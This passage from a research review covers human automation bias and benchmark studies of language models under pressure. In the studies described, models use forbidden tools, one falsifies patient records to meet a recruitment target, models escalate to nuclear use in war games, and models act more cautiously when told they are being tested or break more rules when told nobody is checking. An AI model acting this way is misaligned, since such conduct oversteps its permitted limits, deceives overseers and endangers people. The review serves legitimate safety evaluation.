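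The system's verdict raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, participants gave up a correct answer in 138 of 774 trials, or 18%, about the same rate as the public in the aircraft experiment. They did so in 33% of trials when they had been guessing and 7% when they had felt certain.

Wrong verdicts reduced accuracy by 44% after a 2-second view and 31% after a 10-second view. Time pressure may have made people easier to mislead, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

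### When a person improves on the machine

In the face experiment, the system alone would have got 72 of the 78 pairs right, while people with its help averaged about 62. They caught some of its mistakes but overruled many more of its correct answers.

The puzzle experiment had the opposite result. Hurried people scored 0.51 alone and about 0.75 with the AI's advice, which was higher than the 0.70 or so the AI would have scored alone. The AI gave poor advice 40% of the time, which left people more to correct, and they could check its reasoning against rules on the screen.

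Suppose a machine gets 92 of 100 decisions right, and its supervisor corrects half of the 8 errors but also overrules 5% of the correct decisions. The supervisor fixes 4 decisions and spoils between 4 and 5, which makes the results slightly worse if all errors are equally bad. But the supervisor is well worth having if the corrections prevent airliners from being shot down and each error they introduce only wastes an interceptor.

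Participants also differed in how much poor advice they followed. When Swaroop and colleagues divided them on this measure, the half that followed less outperformed both the AI and people working alone. The other half did not clearly outperform the AI. People's reliance on the AI in the first ten minutes predicted their reliance in the next ten, whereas personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. An employer could therefore learn more about how much someone will rely on an AI from a short test that includes deliberately wrong advice than from a questionnaire.

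### Why hurry has different effects

The effect of time pressure seems to depend on whether it comes before or after the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had before and after the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of time before the suggestion depended on the task.

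A likely explanation is that changing one's mind takes time. When people have already answered and must respond to advice quickly, keeping the first answer is easiest, which protects them from bad advice but also stops them from using good advice. When the advice is on the screen from the start, accepting it is easiest. The puzzle results fit this explanation, because the timer significantly increased reliance on poor advice when people saw the advice before answering and had a smaller, less certain effect when they answered first.

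Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Across four bands, from under 5 to over 15 years' experience, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band. Experts have more knowledge with which to check a machine's output, but they may also reject advice that would have helped, as the Copenhagen dispatchers often did.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In an experiment by Rieger and Manzey, people inspected X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance on a machine. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) stress that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. These findings are compatible because people can accept less advice overall and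 still accept a lot of bad advice. Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

Higher stakes might make people check more carefully or panic, but these experiments barely test this because no lives depended on the answers and the rewards were small. In the puzzle experiments, only the best performer in each condition earned a $3 bonus. The cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, regardless of how well they did.

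### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face a related problem when the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

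A driver who has started to steer may not yet understand the situation. Liang and colleagues compared how quickly drivers responded with how much warning researchers recommended. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond and needed a further 6 seconds to take over well. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 74 metres before the driver responds and about 240 metres by the end of the recommended warning. These figures are consistent with the simulator study that gave drivers two seconds before a curve, in which none stayed on the road.

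Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds' warning, but some researchers found that drivers still had a poor grasp of their surroundings after that time. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. An average is a poor basis for a safety limit because some drivers take far longer than most. But drivers may ignore a very early warning because it can seem like a false alarm. One study found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour but too long at 80.

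Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where response times can differ substantially from those in real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average to respond, perhaps because they were test drivers who expected to intervene.

These results suggest that the time someone needs to press a button is a poor guide to the time they need to make a decision, whether in a car or at a weapon's console.

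### Training, uncertainty and forced pauses

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. Cadets and experienced pathologists were harder to mislead or relied less on the AI, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training. In a stronger test, researchers would give exercises with planted errors to half of a class, then compare how often each half followed bad advice and rejected good advice.

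Telling the cadets how far to trust an adviser also changed their behaviour, but the aircraft experiment could not show whether this helped, because the researchers made the "well-tested" adviser wrong as often as the other one. A reliable estimate of uncertainty for each answer might work better.

More information can help people use automation accurately. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment in which students chose uninhabited vehicles for missions, cites earlier work by the same researchers that found a small to medium benefit. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, used a similar task and found that additional information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation.

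In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, which could be harmful in an emergency.

Making people answer before they see the advice forces them to pause. In the puzzle experiment, this raised the average time hurried people took from 41 seconds to 55. On hard puzzles, it raised scores from 55% to 70% among people who tended to follow poor advice. More sceptical participants became no more accurate and were usually slower. A pause is therefore most useful for hard decisions and for people who tend to follow poor advice, and only if there is enough time. A 45-second limit, for example, would allow for the average time people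 took when they saw the advice first, but not when they answered first.

The pause should probably come before the advice, since Cao and colleagues found that people who had more time after seeing the AI's advice followed it more. An air-defence display could hide the computer's classification for a few seconds while the operator makes their own. This would not fully solve the problem, because many people in the aircraft and face experiments gave up correct answers even though they had also answered first.

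### Fear, rank and responsibility for a death

A laboratory cannot make people believe that a missile is about to kill them, though medical simulations come a little closer to that kind of stress. Hou and colleagues describe one in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. If fear affects weapons crews in the same way, they may still follow the firing procedure correctly but be less able to notice that it doesn't fit the situation.

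The experiments also left out rank. Participants made their own decisions, advised by software or by an analyst with no power over them. In an operations room, a junior operator who doubts the machine may have to contradict a superior who believes it. The operator might defer to both, or a good commander might encourage the doubt, but experiments on individuals cannot show which is more common.

Responsibility for a death is the hardest part of a real emergency to reproduce in a laboratory. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to decide on simulated drone strikes in 4 or 15 seconds, sometimes with advice from an AI. Participants then rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4.

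These drops are small, and there is no sign that they changed what people did. The only reported effect on the choice to attack came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult scenarios, such as those where a strike could kill civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops. They then saw an image of the outcome. Someone who expected real deaths and an inquiry might check the machine more carefully, or might follow its advice to have a defence afterwards.

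Experiments also contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, and participants usually finished in about 12 minutes. In real use, an operator may work with a machine for months before it makes a serious mistake. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate the rate of these errors with the most accurate machines.

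## Tests of AI models in simulated crises

In the laboratory experiments, a person made the final decision. Other researchers give that decision to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a simulated crisis. They can run the same crisis thousands of times and change a single sentence between runs, which is impossible with a real emergency. In some tests, the model leads a country through a war game. In others, it does office or laboratory work while researchers check whether it breaks a stated rule to meet a deadline or target.

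### The first war games

Discussions of these tests usually start with two studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear use, and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison with humans is valuable because some scenarios would push anyone towards force.

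### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions. A nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy cities scored 850.

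Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. The table leaves out three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. Its median peak score rose from 175, the score for moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances (counting both sides when it played itself) and in all eight with a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, so the evidence that a deadline makes a model more extreme comes mainly from GPT-5.2.

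In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and it changed this order to all-out nuclear war. It did the same in another game after GPT-5.2 chose a final warning. By Payne's account, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, although some of the paper's footnotes also describe GPT-5.2's two cases as choices.

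The games with and without deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and shifts of power. One deadline scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and another included the statement that when the alternative was national annihilation, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

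The best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect comes from a simulated dispute over mining rights, in which neither country's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games. But there were only two games, and the scenario also stressed that the winner would take everything. A stronger test would run the same scenario many times with and without the deadline.

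The rules also rewarded force, because the side that escalated further usually gained territory. None of the models chose one of the eight concessions on the list, but a player trying to win had little reason to. A player who was behind on the last turn had little to lose by gambling. Payne's tournament had no human players, who might have done much the same under these rules.

Finally, Payne's deadlines counted turns, not seconds, so a model could reason for any length of time before each move. His games therefore show how a model behaves as a known deadline approaches, not how it behaves with too little time to reason. Other tests use a running clock. In one of them, Gaia2, cited in *Late but Valuable* (2026), models did worse on time-sensitive tasks when set to reason harder.

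### War games with later models

Later studies have tested more models, but they mostly vary the wording, country or language rather than the deadline. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Most of these answers chose a threat rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely both to avoid escalation altogether (58%) and to use nuclear weapons (1.9%).

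Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. This makes it more likely that the stories in Payne's deadline games, as well as the time limits, affected the results.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers matched on only 43% of questions. One game per scenario is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do next time.

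*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the text primed them for coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

Most of these games measure how far a model escalates, which is a poor guide to whether its actions are lawful. A small attack on a village can be illegal when a much larger one on a military base might not be. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to also assess legal risk and harm to civilians.

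### Forbidden tools under pressure

War games rarely give the model a rule to follow. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two simulated software tools that could complete it. One tool was safe, while the instructions forbade the other and described the harm it would do. The scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves.

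The safe tool always returned an error, so a model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it did not use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, such as money, scarce resources or time. In the time messages, the deadline went from more than six months away to less than an hour away. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate of violations.

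| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |
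| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the first covers one round, while the second counts a violation in any of up to 13 rounds. The extra chances alone would raise the second figure. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in every round, independently of the others, it would use the tool at least once in about 47% of 13-round runs, almost exactly the rate that Sehwag and colleagues measured.

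By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash would reach 39%, half its measured rate. Something during the run must have made it more likely to break the rule, but the cause could have been the pressure or the repeated errors from the safe tool. Researchers could separate these two effects by sending another group of models 12 neutral reminders.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, more than 99% of the answers were no, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the violations. Yet giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average final violation rate from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the warnings about its effects stayed the same.

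### Targets that honest work cannot meet

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models under more ordinary pressure. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 workplace scenarios in which a model can reach a numerical target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, the model must invite 50 eligible patients to join a medical trial or the trial may be cancelled, but only 30 patients qualify. One model rewrote the test results of the other 25 so that they appeared eligible.

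An updated version tested 12 models, most of them from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke rules in 21.2% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Nine of the 12 models broke rules in at least 25% of their runs. Other AI models judged the runs, and at least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5% of them, but no person checked their verdicts.

Li and colleagues did not run the scenarios without a target, so these rates don't show how much the pressure added. With weaker pressure, where the instructions described the target as desirable, the 12 models broke rules in an average of about 29% of runs. When the instructions demanded the target, the average was 33%. GPT-5.5, however, broke rules less often when the target was demanded, in 17.5% of runs compared with 25% when it was described as desirable.

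Newer models were not always safer. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. It fell in five of the nine product families, though usually by too little to rule out chance. A company that replaces the model in an emergency system therefore needs to repeat its tests.

Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own violations, and the models called their conduct unethical in 247 of 298 cases. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) likewise describes agents that justify violations as necessary to help the user when a task is urgent and the resources it needs are blocked. If models break rules they can recognise, stating the rules more clearly is unlikely to be enough. A separate monitor that blocks forbidden actions, like the simple backup controllers in some vehicles, does not rely on the model to follow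 the rules.

### When breaking the rule is right

Neither benchmark measures the harm that obeying a rule can cause. A model that gives up gets a perfect score, because delay hurts nobody in the simulation. That is reasonable for a test about falsifying medical records, where the rule should hold, but it is a poor way to test a rescue robot or a car in front of an ambulance, where delay can hurt people.

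Tests of robots come closer to measuring the downsides of caution. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) separates correct compliance from overcompliance. For example, a robot within a metre of a person must move at no more than 30% of full speed, and one that refuses to move at all counts as overcompliant. But the safety rules override every operator command, so an operator could not authorise the robot to go faster to reach someone trapped by a fire.

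*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) includes tasks with no hazard, tasks that are safe only after the robot removes a hazard, and tasks that are unsafe whatever it does. For example, the robot has to move a power strip before it can safely water a nearby plant. If it refuses the task, it avoids the danger but leaves the plant unwatered. Tasks like this distinguish a capable robot from an overly cautious one, although the robot doesn't have to break a rule to succeed.

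Few disaster tests have measured how well an AI model would manage an emergency. *RESPONSE* (2025) tests common sense about which resources are missing in a disaster and what people should do within a given time. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) uses language models to simulate residents fleeing in an evacuation. Planners could use the simulation to compare evacuation strategies or ways of allocating resources, but it doesn't test a model in the emergency manager's role.

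A fairer test of rule-breaking would use pairs of scenarios. In one version, the junction in front of the ambulance is empty and the car should cross the stop line. In the other, a cyclist is coming and the car should wait. With 100 pairs, a model that never crosses would make 100 correct decisions out of 200. A model that crosses at 90 of the empty junctions and 5 of the occupied ones would make 185. A benchmark that counted only violations would rank the first model higher, because it has none and the second has 95.

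Even this score treats every error alike, although hitting a cyclist is much worse than delaying an ambulance by forty seconds. Test designers would have to weight errors by severity and decide which actions count as right. That would be difficult where people disagree, as they do about mounting the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass. If an answer comes too late, they should score whatever the system does by default instead.

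### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it recognises a test, or more recklessly if it treats the test as a game. Chupilkin (2026) measured the first effect in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asking 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 while varying the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half of the 12,800 trials added one sentence telling the model that this was a test of alignment with human values.

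The extra sentence made all 20 models less willing, cutting the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12, mainly because success and public support mattered less.

This does not show that the models were deceiving anyone, since the sentence could have indicated what kind of answer the researcher wanted. But it means that an obvious safety test can make a model look more cautious than it would be in use. Chupilkin recommends comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones. PropensityBench offers some related evidence. One of its six kinds of pressure suggested that nobody was checking the agent's actions, and this also increased violations.

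War games may have the opposite bias. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a board game in which launching a nuclear weapon is always the best move, because only one side has such weapons and using them wins the game. A model that launches may therefore just be playing well. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when the instructions are in Japanese than when they are in English.

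Researchers have dealt with the possible effects of wording in several ways. Payne had each model play both countries, and the models' styles of play persisted, which suggests that the descriptions of the countries did not cause those styles. Jensen and colleagues repeated every question, shuffled the options and, for a sample, added "None of the above". Li and colleagues changed how the instructions described the target but kept the files and tools the same.

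These checks make comparisons between models more reliable, but a model's rate can still depend on how the task is framed. Li and colleagues found that models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant application, although the work was nearly identical. Sensitivity to wording is also dangerous because an emergency official cannot be expected to choose words that a model handles well.

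### From a simulated crisis to a working system

Li and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot estimate how often deployed systems will misbehave. A benchmark measures only how often a model breaks a rule when the rule conflicts with a target. The rate in deployment also depends on how often such conflicts arise and how many violations are blocked. For example, if a model breaks the rule in 25% of conflicts, conflicts arise in one of every 1,000 real tasks, and a monitor blocks nine out of ten violations, about 2.5 violations will get through in every 100,000 tasks.

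A test also needs to cover the whole system, including the tools the model can use and the people who must approve its actions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For those states, a more realistic war game would have a model advise a human leader. Researchers could then measure how often the leader rejects bad advice, as they have already measured with cadets and pathologists.

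Operators could collect some of the missing evidence without letting the model act. A dispatch centre could run the model in the background on live calls and record what it would have done, much as the Copenhagen trial recorded alerts that dispatchers never saw. This would show how often rules and urgent needs conflict, and whether the models that break the most rules in benchmarks also do so on real calls. It would not show what would have happened if the model had acted, so emergency services could also test it in exercises that include a few cases in which the usual rule is wrong.
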